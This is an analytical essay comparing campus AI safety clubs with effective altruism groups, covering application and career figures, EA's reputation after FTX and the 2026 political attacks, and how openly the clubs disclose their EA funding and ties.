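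Rising public interest in AI explains some of the later growth but not the surge at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, because students applied before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November. Public interest was higher by the end of the year that Jeyapragasan described. By 2024, Lucy and Josh thought the popularity of language models was one reason their club had grown so fast, along with the size of the university and its students' concern about fairness. An EA group gains less from public interest in AI, so the gap in applications would have grown even if no student had been put off by EA's name.

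### What a fivefold gap is worth

Supporters of the EA route can reasonably reply that applying takes little effort. A commenter on Jeyapragasan's post pointed out that people who join EA often devote much of their lives to it and stay for years, and that nobody yet knew whether AI safety clubs would inspire the same commitment. Jeyapragasan partly agreed, saying that the AI safety clubs were too new for early promise to prove much, and that many of the people likely to achieve the most had come to EA first and switched to AI later.

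The number of lasting AI safety careers a club produces is its number of applicants multiplied by the share who go on to such careers. If one type of group attracts five times as many applicants as the other, the smaller group's applicants must be five times as likely to go on to those careers for both to produce the same number.

Of the 230 applicants at Harvard and MIT, 57% enrolled, and 46% of those who enrolled were still attending late in the term. That left 60 people, or 26% of applicants. If one in ten of those 60 goes on to a lasting career in AI safety, that makes six people, or 2.6% of applicants. An EA group with a fifth as many applicants would have 46, so 13% of them would have to go on to such careers to match that number.

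The EA group could make up some of the difference by keeping more of its applicants. If the average of 32 applications covers all ten of CEA's supported groups, they had about 320 applicants in autumn 2024. Only 113 people finished the groups' introductory fellowships in all of 2024, so at most about 35% of the autumn applicants can have finished by the end of the year. That is higher than 26%, but not by enough to make up the whole difference.

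| | AI safety route | EA route, to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 230 | 46 |
| Still there near the end | 60 (26%) | 16 (35%) |
| Lasting careers in AI safety | 6 (assumed) | 6 |
| Careers per applicant | 2.6% | 13% |
| Careers per person who stayed | 10% | 37.5% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a different figure would give the same ratio between the columns. People who finish the EA course would have to be nearly four times as likely to end up in AI safety as people who stayed with the AI safety course. Some of an EA group's most committed members will choose global health or animal welfare, so the group needs an even higher success rate if its organiser counts only AI careers. If half of its lasting careers were in AI, it would need 12 in all from 16 people. An organiser who values careers in every cause equally would need only six.

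The EA route looks much better if the gap in applications is smaller. If the AI safety course drew only twice as many applicants as the EA group, the EA group would have 115, and about 40 would finish. To produce as many people working on AI safety, the EA group would need 15% of its finishers to go into the field, against 10% for the AI safety course. Deeper commitment among EA members could easily account for that difference. Much therefore depends on how far the fivefold gap would shrink if both clubs had the same staff, office and care over advertising, which nobody has tried.

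Extra applicants are also worth less once a course is full, because a club with 60 places can still teach only 60 students if five times as many apply. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech accepted about a third of its applicants, and organisers believed they had turned away several excellent people for lack of places. A surplus does let a club be more selective, which many organisers want. In the 2024 poll, nine thought introductory courses should accept fewer than half of their applicants, and two disagreed.

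This calculation matters only when the same organisers must choose which course to run. If few students would have applied for both, as the Carnegie Mellon report suggests, a campus with enough organisers to run both courses gains by offering them.

Organisers have counted how many people reach the early steps of this chain, but they have only guesses for the later ones. Application numbers are well documented for a few AI safety clubs, as is the average for the EA groups that CEA supports most closely. Enrolment and attendance are known roughly for Harvard, MIT and Georgia Tech.

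It isn't clear that EA groups are better than AI safety groups at turning people who finish a course into active members. CEA counted 36 highly engaged members, meaning people who are starting to act substantially on EA principles, at its supported groups in 2024. That was about one for every three people who finished a fellowship that year. In 2025 it counted 84, when 235 people finished. Georgia Tech's rate of under 20% looks worse, but it counts everyone who starts the fellowship. Only about half of them finish, so the share among finishers could be as high as 40%. CEA and the Georgia Tech group also define engagement differently, and some of CEA's highly engaged members probably took the course in an earlier year. When CEA set targets for its groups in 2024, it hoped that by 2026–27 each would have at least 50 students finishing a fellowship and at least eight newly engaged people a year,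 a ratio of about one in six.

The figures on careers are weaker. About 15 of the 33 participants at Georgia Tech in 2022 said they planned to work in AI safety, but they said so soon after a course that had spent weeks on its importance. British Columbia's founders asked participants anonymously, at the first and last sessions, how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. On a five-point scale, the average rose from 3.41 to 3.69 and the median stayed at 3.5. Even this small rise may only reflect who answered, since there were 22 answers the first time and 16 the second. If the six people missing from the second survey had averaged about 2.7 at the start, the average would have risen by that much without anyone changing their mind.

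Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and believe the club influenced at least some of them. That is a good result for about 50 participants, though Josh had expected more. Georgia Tech's 15 or more placements amount to about 4% of that year's 359 applications, but some are temporary fellowships, and many of the people placed had presumably joined in earlier years. Kairos traced about 80 people to full-time jobs at AI safety organisations, screening each case by hand, but they came through its mentoring for club organisers or its research programme, not through a campus club's introductory course.

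No comparable career figure exists for the EA route. When a reader asked CEA in 2026 whether it had assessed its effect on careers, a staff member replied that doing so was a top priority and that they had joined the month before to start building ways to measure it.

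## What the EA name costs, and whether a separate name avoids the cost

Organisers who want a separate club often give EA's reputation as a reason. EA's critics object mainly to four things: the fraud at FTX in 2022, the way EA groups recruit students, EA's part in the warnings about AI that the Trump administration attacked in September 2026, and EA's closeness to the companies that build AI. These complaints come from different people, and giving a student club a different name addresses some of them much better than others.

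### FTX and what students made of it

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was for a time the public face of effective altruism. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, traces the connection to a lunch in 2012 with William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. FTX collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. EA had grown steadily until the collapse and went through several difficult years afterwards.

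Jeyapragasan, who was helping to run MIT's AI safety club that winter, had expected students at top universities to hold FTX against EA. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, Jeyapragasan wrote that the scandals had justifiably hurt EA's name but had affected students much less than expected, and that most students saw the crash as an example of cryptocurrency being crazy or fake. Jeyapragasan also cited a Rethink Priorities survey in which only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX.

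The 20% figure offers little reassurance, because most people who say they have heard of EA can't explain what it is. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, 12% said they had heard of EA, but only 1% to 2% could explain it by a generous standard, and fewer than 1% by a strict one. Some 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. In the same survey, 16% of all adults had heard of FTX, down from 19% in 2024. If Jeyapragasan's figure covered everyone who said they had heard of EA, it mostly describes the general public, and people who know what EA is are probably much more likely to have heard of FTX.

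Campus interviews after FTX's collapse give better evidence about students. Interviewers asked students what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that only 13 of the 233 respondents who had encountered EA (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried, even indirectly. These questions would not identify a student who thought less of EA because of FTX but still defined it as a movement about effective giving.

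Other surveys asked people directly whether they approved. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* discusses a YouGov poll taken after the collapse, and *Pulse 2024* describes the first round of the Rethink Priorities survey.

| Survey | Whose opinion | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, after FTX | Americans who said they had heard of EA | 81% | no figure |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Could explain EA, strict standard | 51% | 38% |
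| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | Could explain EA, generous standard | 70% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2025 | Could explain EA, either standard | 65–70% | 20–28% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2025 | Had not heard of EA, read a short description | 57% | 7% |

People who recognised only the words "effective altruism" probably inflated YouGov's figure, since almost everyone approves of altruism that is effective. The rows for people who could explain EA are based on few respondents, since 1% of 5,600 is 56 people. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change between 2024 and 2025, so the apparent improvement under the strict standard may be due to chance.

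People who know the movement are more likely than others to dislike it, and FTX seems to be one reason. Among those who passed the strict test in 2025, people who had heard of FTX gave EA an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not. The gap may overstate FTX's effect, because people who follow the news closely enough to know about FTX may also have other objections.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many students the EA name puts off. At New York University in 2022, 7.4% of students could explain what EA was. If 20% to 28% of those students disliked it, as in the 2025 survey, an EA group that lost all of them would lose roughly 1.5% to 2% of its possible audience. Dislike on that scale could not explain a fivefold gap in applications, which would require four out of five interested students to stay away.

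The EA name may well put off a larger share of students at the universities where most of these groups operate. Rethink Priorities found that people who had attended certain elite universities knew EA better than other graduates did, and more people everywhere must have heard of it since September 2026. As a made-up example, if half of the students who would consider an AI course now know EA, and a quarter of those avoid anything connected with it, an EA group would lose one in eight prospective students. So even a big rise in awareness would not produce a fivefold gap unless opinion also became much worse.

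Some people's opinions of EA also matter more to a club than others', which an average doesn't show. Georgia Tech's club needed its dean of computing to approve of a research centre, and a club that seeks a faculty adviser may have only a handful of candidates. One professor who associates EA with fraud can do such a club more harm than 20 undergraduates who do. No published survey seems to cover professors' views of EA.

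Low awareness also means that the name attracts few people. *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* describes a survey at New York University. Among the students most sympathetic to EA's ideas who could also imagine changing career to do the most good, only 21.8% (12 people) already knew what EA was. In *Rekindling the Fire*, a talk meant to encourage new organisers, Jessica McCurdy, CEA's head of groups, put broad awareness of EA at 2% and said that the brand "isn't dead—it's just beginning". Her optimism was reasonable before September 2026, but since then many people have first heard of EA from its opponents.

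### Retreats, pay and the word "cult"

Complaints about recruiting come mostly from students who have seen an EA group up close. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia's EA group recalled that the "rumor on the street" was that the club was a cult. The student joined anyway, loved the introductory fellowship, and within three months had gone to San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat that felt exclusive. Almost everyone there said that AI safety was the most important cause. The student went home agreeing, but months later felt "duped".

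The essay explains how this can happen without anyone intending to manipulate. Newcomers at a retreat hear confident claims on subjects they know little about. They are there to meet people, so they have no time to look anything up, and disagreeing in front of strangers is uncomfortable. After five days they believe more than they have had a chance to check. They also learn which views win approval. At EA events, people approved when the student cared about AI safety and expected a justification for not caring. The former president, who knew Columbia best, admitted to writing more aggressively than planned and suspected that the essay overestimated how much discussion leaders influence people.

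The essay also objects to organisers' pay. Other student clubs run on volunteers, but the president had received what the essay calls an outrageous amount of money, and expected the campus newspaper to publish a hostile article if it found out. The essay proposes paying only organisers who need the money, or cutting the rate to about $15 an hour.

A separately named AI safety club can easily repeat all this. The people at the retreat were promoting AI safety, and AI safety organisers use many of the same methods. Jeyapragasan helped run a retreat, two technical bootcamps and a three-week research programme on AI strategy, alongside the clubs at Harvard and MIT. Harvard's club had its own office, and Kairos still offers stipends to some organisers. Students who call a club a cult because of its free trips and social pressure will say the same of a club with "AI" in its name.

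A separate name does help with one version of the complaint. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* accuses the movement of attracting people with evidence-based charity for the global poor and then steering them towards fear of AI. Columbia's former president described much the same sequence in the introductory fellowship, which began with charity and animals and reached AI in the sixth week. This complaint doesn't apply to a club that advertises AI safety and teaches it, because students know what they are joining.

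### The attacks of September 2026

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned about the risks of advanced AI, and President Trump rejected an international slowdown. Officials then criticized effective altruism. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous".

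*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains why Trump administration officials chose EA as a target. Many effective altruists work on safety at the leading AI companies, and some think that advanced AI has a good chance of destroying humanity. The administration wants to avoid regulation, partly for fear of falling behind China, and attacking EA is a way to discredit worry about AI in general before it leads to laws. EA members are also easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey of the community, 70% were on the left, 75% were white, 68.8% were men, and the average age was 32.

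*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (eNCA, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes the New York Post calling EA a "wacky cult" and a White House memo accusing it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA organisations pushing for tougher rules. An earlier commentary from the right-wing Daily Caller News Foundation had argued that EA-inspired rules would amount to surrender to China. *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (Atwell, 2026) returned to the theme in December on the conservative site Townhall.

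Conservative students are the most likely to mind the EA name, along with students of any politics who hope for jobs in the current administration or in defence. Before the attacks, few conservatives had strong feelings about EA. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities showed a short description of EA to people who had never heard of it. Among Republicans, 50% reacted positively and 10% negatively, compared with 67% and 4% of Democrats, and Republicans were less favourable than the year before. No survey seems to have asked students about EA since September 2026, so nobody knows how much the attacks changed their views.

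The few signs from the autumn do not suggest that EA groups have collapsed. Zachary Robinson, who heads CEA, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and that the movement was growing again, citing attendance at its New York conference in October. He chose to explain EA more openly rather than retreat. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire the movement, also defended it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), citing The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with its principles support it. Yale's introductory EA fellowship had 126 members, according to one of its organisers. That is about four times the average number of applications at leading EA groups in autumn 2024, although Yale's earlier numbers are not public and the group may always have been large. Robinson, Singer and the organiser all support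 EA, and a conference draws people who already favour it.

Nolan and Forlini also suggest that the campaign may have failed to achieve its aim. Public anxiety about AI seems to have grown while it ran, and a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans think AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This concern is good for an AI safety club, and perhaps also for an EA group with an AI track.

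A separate name protects a group less from the attacks by Sacks and Hegseth than from the FTX scandal. The fraud at FTX had nothing to do with the content of an alignment course, so a student disgusted by it might still take the course from a group without the EA name. Sacks and Hegseth attacked EA because of what effective altruists say about AI. A student who agrees with them that talk of catastrophe is a pretext for regulation will object to an AI safety club even if it has no connection to EA.

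### Too close to the companies

Some people object to EA for nearly the opposite reason: they want AI slowed or stopped, and see effective altruists as partners of the companies that build it. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (AI Frontiers, November) that the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Williams calls on humanists to take the lead. Torres goes further, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization".

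Anthropic has personal ties to EA. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, was a significant figure in EA's early days but now keeps his distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee and prominent effective altruist. In September 2026, Torres expected a stock market listing by Anthropic to bring billions of dollars to EA.

Left-wing writers make a broader version of the charge. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite adopted the movement because it justified their wealth. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) claims that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It also returns to the FTX scandal, noting that Manifund, which raises money for EA projects, had recently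 hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was herself convicted of fraud.

Students who fear AI or are angry at AI companies are natural members of an AI safety club, so this criticism may matter more to such clubs than the attacks from the right. Some of it also comes from inside the field, where Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published a similar warning in AI Frontiers about utilitarians at AI companies. A new name would do little to reassure these students. They would still ask who pays for the club's dinners, where its members go to work and whether it invites speakers from Anthropic. Several people who commented on Jeyapragasan's article knew of recent graduates who cared about safety but had taken or were applying for capabilities jobs. A club with no connection to EA would have the same problem if its best students went to the same companies.

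### How far a new name protects a club

Most students judge a club in a few seconds, from a poster or the subject line of an email. A separate name helps a group avoid the drawbacks of the EA name at that point, but it no longer helps once a student decides to look into the group.

*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a long article in Stanford's conservative student newspaper, The Stanford Review, is an example of such an investigation. In July, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to help slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, provided organisational support for the letter. Neither has EA in its name, but Wang set out to connect both to EA.

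Wang tied Guidelight to EA through its leaders' careers. Page Hedley joined the EA Forum in 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016, and served as a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. Hedley also advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang had weaker evidence about Steven Adler, citing a job at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist and a donation to a political committee whose money comes largely from Anthropic through another group. Wang tied Encode to EA through the funders listed on its website.

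A reporter could do the same to many campus AI safety groups in an afternoon. Kairos supports them with money largely from Coefficient Giving. Georgia Tech's organisers thanked Open Philanthropy in print. Michigan's club is in the EA Forum's directory, and organisers often publish their retrospectives on that forum, under accounts that show what else they have written. Most of these links are public, so they may not mean that a club is hiding anything, but Wang's method depends only on the links.

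As of early December 2026, no newspaper seems to have done this to a campus AI safety group. The Stanford Review did not name one when it traced Guidelight and Encode, although students had been teaching an AI safety course at Stanford since 2022. Reporters were presumably more interested in organisations that try to influence legislation than in undergraduates reading papers. A club that starts lobbying, or that takes students to meet congressional staff as Georgia Tech's does, gives reporters more reason to look into it.

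Wang's standard of evidence is also so loose that a student who founded a club without help from effective altruists and later accepted a small grant from Kairos would still count as tied to the movement. Clubs therefore can't escape this kind of criticism by cutting most of their ties, and a club that gave up useful funding to do so might gain nothing. Other critics are ready to ignore names altogether. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* says that many effective altruists renounced the label after FTX and other scandals, but that "the ideas endure."

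The same change has happened among professionals. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. It attributes this partly to ambition, since people who want large organisations and political allies find a niche philosophy a hindrance. On that view, these people would have dropped the EA label even if the movement's reputation had been spotless.

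AI safety may gain more protection from actually becoming separate from EA than from using a separate name. Abi Olvera, who has worked on AI policy and has been involved with EA since 2017, thinks this separation is happening. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, notes that AI safety has built its own ways of bringing people in, and that many join because they care about AI and not because of EA. If most of a club's organisers have never been to an EA event, a critic will find much less evidence connecting the club to EA. The founder of Toronto's club, who became interested in AI safety in high school, is closer to this kind of organiser than the founders of the first clubs at Harvard and MIT.

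Some organisers involved in both AI safety and EA have felt no need to hide it. In November 2026, two months after the attacks began, four undergraduates offered in *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues, 2026) to run events for AI safety organisations. To show their experience, they listed the AI safety groups they had founded at the University of California, San Diego, and at Vanderbilt alongside a 50-person EA retreat held that autumn and Yale's EA fellowship. They evidently did not expect AI safety organisations to mind. But their audience was mostly people already in the field, and organisers might leave the EA retreat off a poster for first-year students.

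### Protecting EA from the AI safety club

Sharing a name can also hurt EA's reputation. Jeyapragasan pointed out that successful community building often involves spending that looks strange for a charity, such as salaries for student organisers, rented offices and workshops at large venues. People tolerate this more readily from a technical club than from a group with "altruism" in its name. A student who sees catered dinners at a computer science society thinks of company sponsorship, but at an altruism society the same student wonders why the money did not go to malaria nets. Jeyapragasan suggested that a separate name would at least keep some of this criticism away from EA, even if the two groups had similar motives.

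McCurdy asked organisers to think of EA's brand as a "common good". All EA groups share one name, so a careless group can damage the others while suffering only a small part of the harm itself. An AI safety club that exaggerates the danger in its advertising or runs a high-pressure retreat does less harm to EA's global health work if it has its own name. The same reasoning is also an argument against dropping the EA name. Each club that drops it improves its own position a little, but the public hears less about what effective altruists do well and more from their critics. Olvera complained in October that much of the movement was staying silent while the administration and the media singled it out.

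Events in 2026 suggest that separate names do little to shield EA once a dispute becomes national. AI company employees wrote the July letter with support from nonprofits that don't have EA in their names, and company executives issued the September warnings, but officials still blamed effective altruism. A small scandal at a campus AI safety club might affect only the club, because few outsiders would take an interest, but in a larger one critics would look for a connection to EA and find it.

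### "AI safety" is a loaded name too

A club that replaces "effective altruism" with "AI safety" takes on a name with political associations of its own. The US government had an AI Safety Institute, a testing and standards body inside the Commerce Department. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the Trump administration planned a new name that kept the word "safety". Days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes his promise that the center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The administration seems to have objected more to the word "safety" than to the testing, since an early draft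 of the first announcement gave the agency largely the same duties as before.

Olvera writes that most of the AI safety people Olvera knows work on concrete problems such as computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls. Many of them, Olvera says, would rather not be called "AI safety" because they don't want the public to confuse them with the minority who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone.

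A student group at the University of Virginia appears to have made a similar change. Its website, logo and footer call it the Virginia AI Security Initiative, but the site's description for search engines still calls it the Virginia AI Safety Initiative, which is probably an earlier name. The organisers do not explain the change on their home page, and there seems to be no public explanation elsewhere. The attacks on EA are unlikely to be the reason. The site was advertising a meeting on August 26, 2026, a few weeks before the attacks began, although the organisers may have changed the name later and left the old notice up. They may have wanted to appeal to students heading for jobs in national security, many of which are a couple of hours away in Washington, or to follow the government's vocabulary.

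The group has changed little else. It keeps its initials, VAISI, and its home page still includes "The Case for AI Safety" and mentions existential risks.

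## Whether a separate group hides its EA ties

A student can spend a year in an AI safety group without anyone mentioning effective altruism, even if effective altruists founded the group, chose its readings and paid for its dinners. Some critics call this recruitment under a false name. Organisers can answer that the group is about AI safety and has never claimed otherwise.

### Money, people and reading lists

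Nearly every club is tied to EA through its curriculum, because the standard introductory course came out of EA Cambridge. Bristol's student group, BAISC, credits BlueDot Impact's version and a technical course called ARENA in *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group*, but the credit doesn't mention that an EA group organised the original course.

Many organisers also came to the subject through EA. In Oxford AI Safety Initiative's *Meet OAISI's Executive Committee*, president James Lester describes becoming concerned about extreme AI risks "through the effective altruism community in 2022". EA conferences are another link, since organisers may meet one another or hear about funding there. Retreat guests are a weaker link. The Harvard and MIT clubs hold a joint weekend retreat every semester, and AISST mentions researchers from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic at past workshops.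 Some effective altruists work at these places, but a guest's employer doesn't show what the guest believes.

The EA Forum's directory of groups lists some AI safety clubs, including Stanford AI Alignment, the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative and MAISI at Michigan. An effective altruist new to one of these universities would find the club there, but a first-year computer science student has no reason to check the directory.

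Critics pay most attention to money, and the best-documented case involves the AI safety clubs at Harvard and MIT. Both get support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit that helps students do AI safety research. Open Philanthropy recommended five grants to CBAI specifically for the two clubs. It described the early grants on its website, and several pages describe the later ones, including Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

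| Date | Club | Amount | Purpose | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | MIT | $143,751 | Renting an office | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Harvard | $151,678 | Leasing an office | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | Harvard | $550,000 | AI safety education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
| December 2023 | MIT | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space | Good Ventures |
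| October 2024 | Both | $1,170,000 | Operating costs | Good Ventures |

These grants add up to about $2.6 million. Open Philanthropy also recommended $387,741 for CBAI's outreach and teaching, part of which supported the two clubs, and $78,000 for a workshop for university organisers. The Oxford group received much less. Good Ventures lists two grants totalling £23,575 for access to a shared office.

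The published purposes of the grants don't mention effective altruism. Open Philanthropy filed them under building the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks, which is also what the clubs say they do. The descriptions are only a sentence or two long, but nothing in them suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted the clubs to produce effective altruists.

A newer club's funding is harder to trace. Since July 2025, Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* has directed AI safety groups to Kairos, which received $886,285 from Good Ventures to support such groups. A club can truthfully name Kairos as its funder, and a student who looks Kairos up will find an AI safety organisation. The student would have to look up Kairos's own funders to find the name that a Harvard or MIT student could have found directly in 2023.

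### What the clubs' websites disclose

MIT's club has been the most open. In June 2026, MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* named Coefficient Giving as the club's funder, gave the funder's former name, and identified CBAI as the parent organisation of both the MIT and Harvard clubs, though it did not mention EA. But the club has a second website, whose front page named no funder in October. It advertised over 300 active members, 43 papers by members and alumni, and free food at the fellowship. Whether an MIT student learns who funds the club may depend on which site they find first.

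In September 2025, neither the Harvard club's front page nor AI Safety Student Team's *Our Mission* named the club's funder or EA, and neither did its fellowship page in February 2026. The organisers can hardly have been trying to keep this secret, since MIT's organisers had published the name of the Harvard club's parent organisation. Probably nobody at Harvard thought to include it. Both front pages list organisations that members have worked with, and those names help to attract applicants.

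The Oxford group's About page mentions no funder or EA tie, although it recommends courses by BlueDot Impact and a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that came out of EA. In a profile on the separate committee page, Lester invites people from "an EA, policy or less technical background" to get in touch. The Virginia AI Security Initiative's home page mentioned neither funders nor EA in August 2026.

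Of these four clubs, only MIT's named its main funder, and none explained how the club as a whole relates to EA. Four well-known clubs are a small sample, and students often rewrite their websites. The omission is understandable, since most student clubs never explain their founders' other memberships, and an organiser who joined in 2025 may not know that the club began among effective altruists.

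### The charge of concealment

Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post wrote a long report on these clubs in July 2023, which the Anchorage Daily News also published as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). The report's subtitle, quoted in the EA Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, begins "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students to fight killer AI".

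Tiku's main example was Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student who had cared mostly about animal welfare before joining the university's EA group. In 2022 Mukobi helped start Stanford AI Alignment. That September he emailed student mailing lists about a for-credit seminar on AI safety. The email warned of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and offered free boba tea at the introduction, but did not mention EA or longtermism. His blog post launching the club had also mentioned "reputational hazards" and said the organisers would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", apparently meaning professors who didn't share their concerns. Tiku counted the association with EA among the field's reputational hazards.

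Tiku did not accuse Mukobi of lying, and the email described the subject of the seminar frankly. But a reader could easily conclude that he left EA out because it would have put people off. The line about professors is more troubling, because a student taking the seminar for credit might have liked to hear from the people on campus who knew the most about AI and thought the argument was wrong.

The sums in the article also looked strange for a student club. Open Philanthropy's fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. An Open Philanthropy employee replied publicly that the salary figure applied to students who took a gap year to organise full time in an expensive city, and that most grants were far smaller. One American organiser's typical budget was about $7,500: $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services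 and $3,000 for an annual retreat. Harvard and MIT were exceptions, each with about $290,000 a year, nearly 40 times that budget, if they shared the 2024 grant equally and it lasted two years.

Jeyapragasan gave critics a better argument than Tiku did. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* lists reasons for effective altruists to put more effort into AI safety groups. One is that people more readily accept spending that looks strange for a charity when nobody does it in the name of altruism, even if the group's motives resemble an EA group's. Another is that members will naturally meet effective altruists, who do much of the organising and write much of the reading, and that some members "will be sympathetic to the ideas".

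A critic could conclude from these remarks that effective altruists start a second club with similar motives to their EA group and the same source of money. On this reading, they choose a name that attracts students who would have ignored the EA group and that makes the spending look normal, then wait for some members to come round to EA. The critic might compare this to a church that offers free English classes under a neutral name and hopes some of the pupils will convert.

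Other effective altruists described the clubs in ways that support this critic. When *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) introduced that club, one commenter welcomed the variety of "EA-aligned student groups". After *Branding AI Safety Groups* recommended fitting a club's image to its audience, a reader compared this to selling the same toothpaste in two tubes, one for white teeth and one for good breath. The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (2023) also quotes an undergraduate who had told The New Yorker that EA was "a huge trend on campus, seeping into everything".

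### What organisers can say in reply

The comparison with the church fails because the founders have different goals. The church runs its classes to win converts, so a pupil who learns English but never attends a service is a disappointment. Effective altruists who start an AI safety club mostly want more people working on AI safety, and they would count a member who joins a research lab as a success even if that member never took an interest in EA. Jeyapragasan argues for AI safety groups on these grounds and mentions sympathy for EA only as a welcome side effect. The argument appeared in a public post addressed to effective altruists who might worry that the new clubs would abandon EA's way of thinking.

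AI safety isn't exclusively an EA concern, either. Jeyapragasan guessed that a large portion of the people working full time on existential risk from AI, and perhaps most of them, were not mainly motivated by concern for everyone's welfare, including that of future generations. Steve Luby, a Stanford professor of medicine who taught a course on human extinction, told Tiku that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. An AI safety club is therefore accurately named even if all its founders are effective altruists, just as a climate club is even if all its founders are socialists.

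This reply was weaker in 2022, before so many people had come to the field without going through EA.

Covarrubias, who wrote the branding guide, describes branding as "an exercise in communicating clearly, not in deception", and the advice to the city group was not to hide its EA connection. At a reader's suggestion, Covarrubias added that a club benefits from making clear whom it isn't for, so that people don't join with the wrong expectations. But an organiser who never brings up EA, and answers honestly when asked about it, has still followed the guide.

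Organisers can also point out that the grants, including the amounts in the table above, are public, and critics do use this kind of information. Fortune (2025) describes how the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small circle of EA donors, and how David Sacks cited the research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The funding is therefore not secret, but public records do little to inform students. A Harvard student would have to discover that CBAI supports the club, look up CBAI's funders, and know or find out that Open Philanthropy was EA's largest funder, which few students would do before accepting a free dinner.

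### EA groups that lead to AI

An EA group can mislead students in the opposite direction, by advertising many causes while its organisers favour one. Stanford Effective Altruism's *The Stanford EA Manifesto* promises "cause prioritization over cause loyalty". But it opens with accelerating AI and lists AI safety first among the six problems the group works on, with global health fourth and animal welfare fifth. The group also says it founded the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which Tiku named as a sponsor of the AI safety club.

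Anyone who reads the first few paragraphs can at least see the Stanford group's preference. The problem is worse when a group starts with charity and reaches AI later, as Columbia's EA group did. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the best-known complaint about deception, the group's former president describes feeling duped. No former member of a separate AI safety club appears to have written a comparable account, though that may be because the clubs are newer or because people who leave a technical society rarely write essays about it.

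The organisers of such a group may only be reflecting their movement's priorities. 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, reported in April that a plurality of EA's efforts now goes to preventing an AI from wiping out humanity. An EA group that gave each cause equal time might therefore give newcomers a false picture of what effective altruists do. It could solve this problem by telling applicants in the first week how its organisers rank the causes, and why. An AI safety club doesn't have this problem, because its name already shows which cause its organisers prioritise.

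### From "appear more mainstream" to "human extinction"

Clubs have become much more open about existential risk from AI. In 2022, the Georgia Tech organiser who encouraged other universities to start AI safety groups suggested leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of publicity to "appear more mainstream". Harvard's founders made their website and meetings "intentionally heavy on research and light on general discussion of existential risk" because they thought a research focus made for a healthier atmosphere than talking about frightening things. They still expected the introductory course to cover risks from unaligned AI, so students would soon hear about them.

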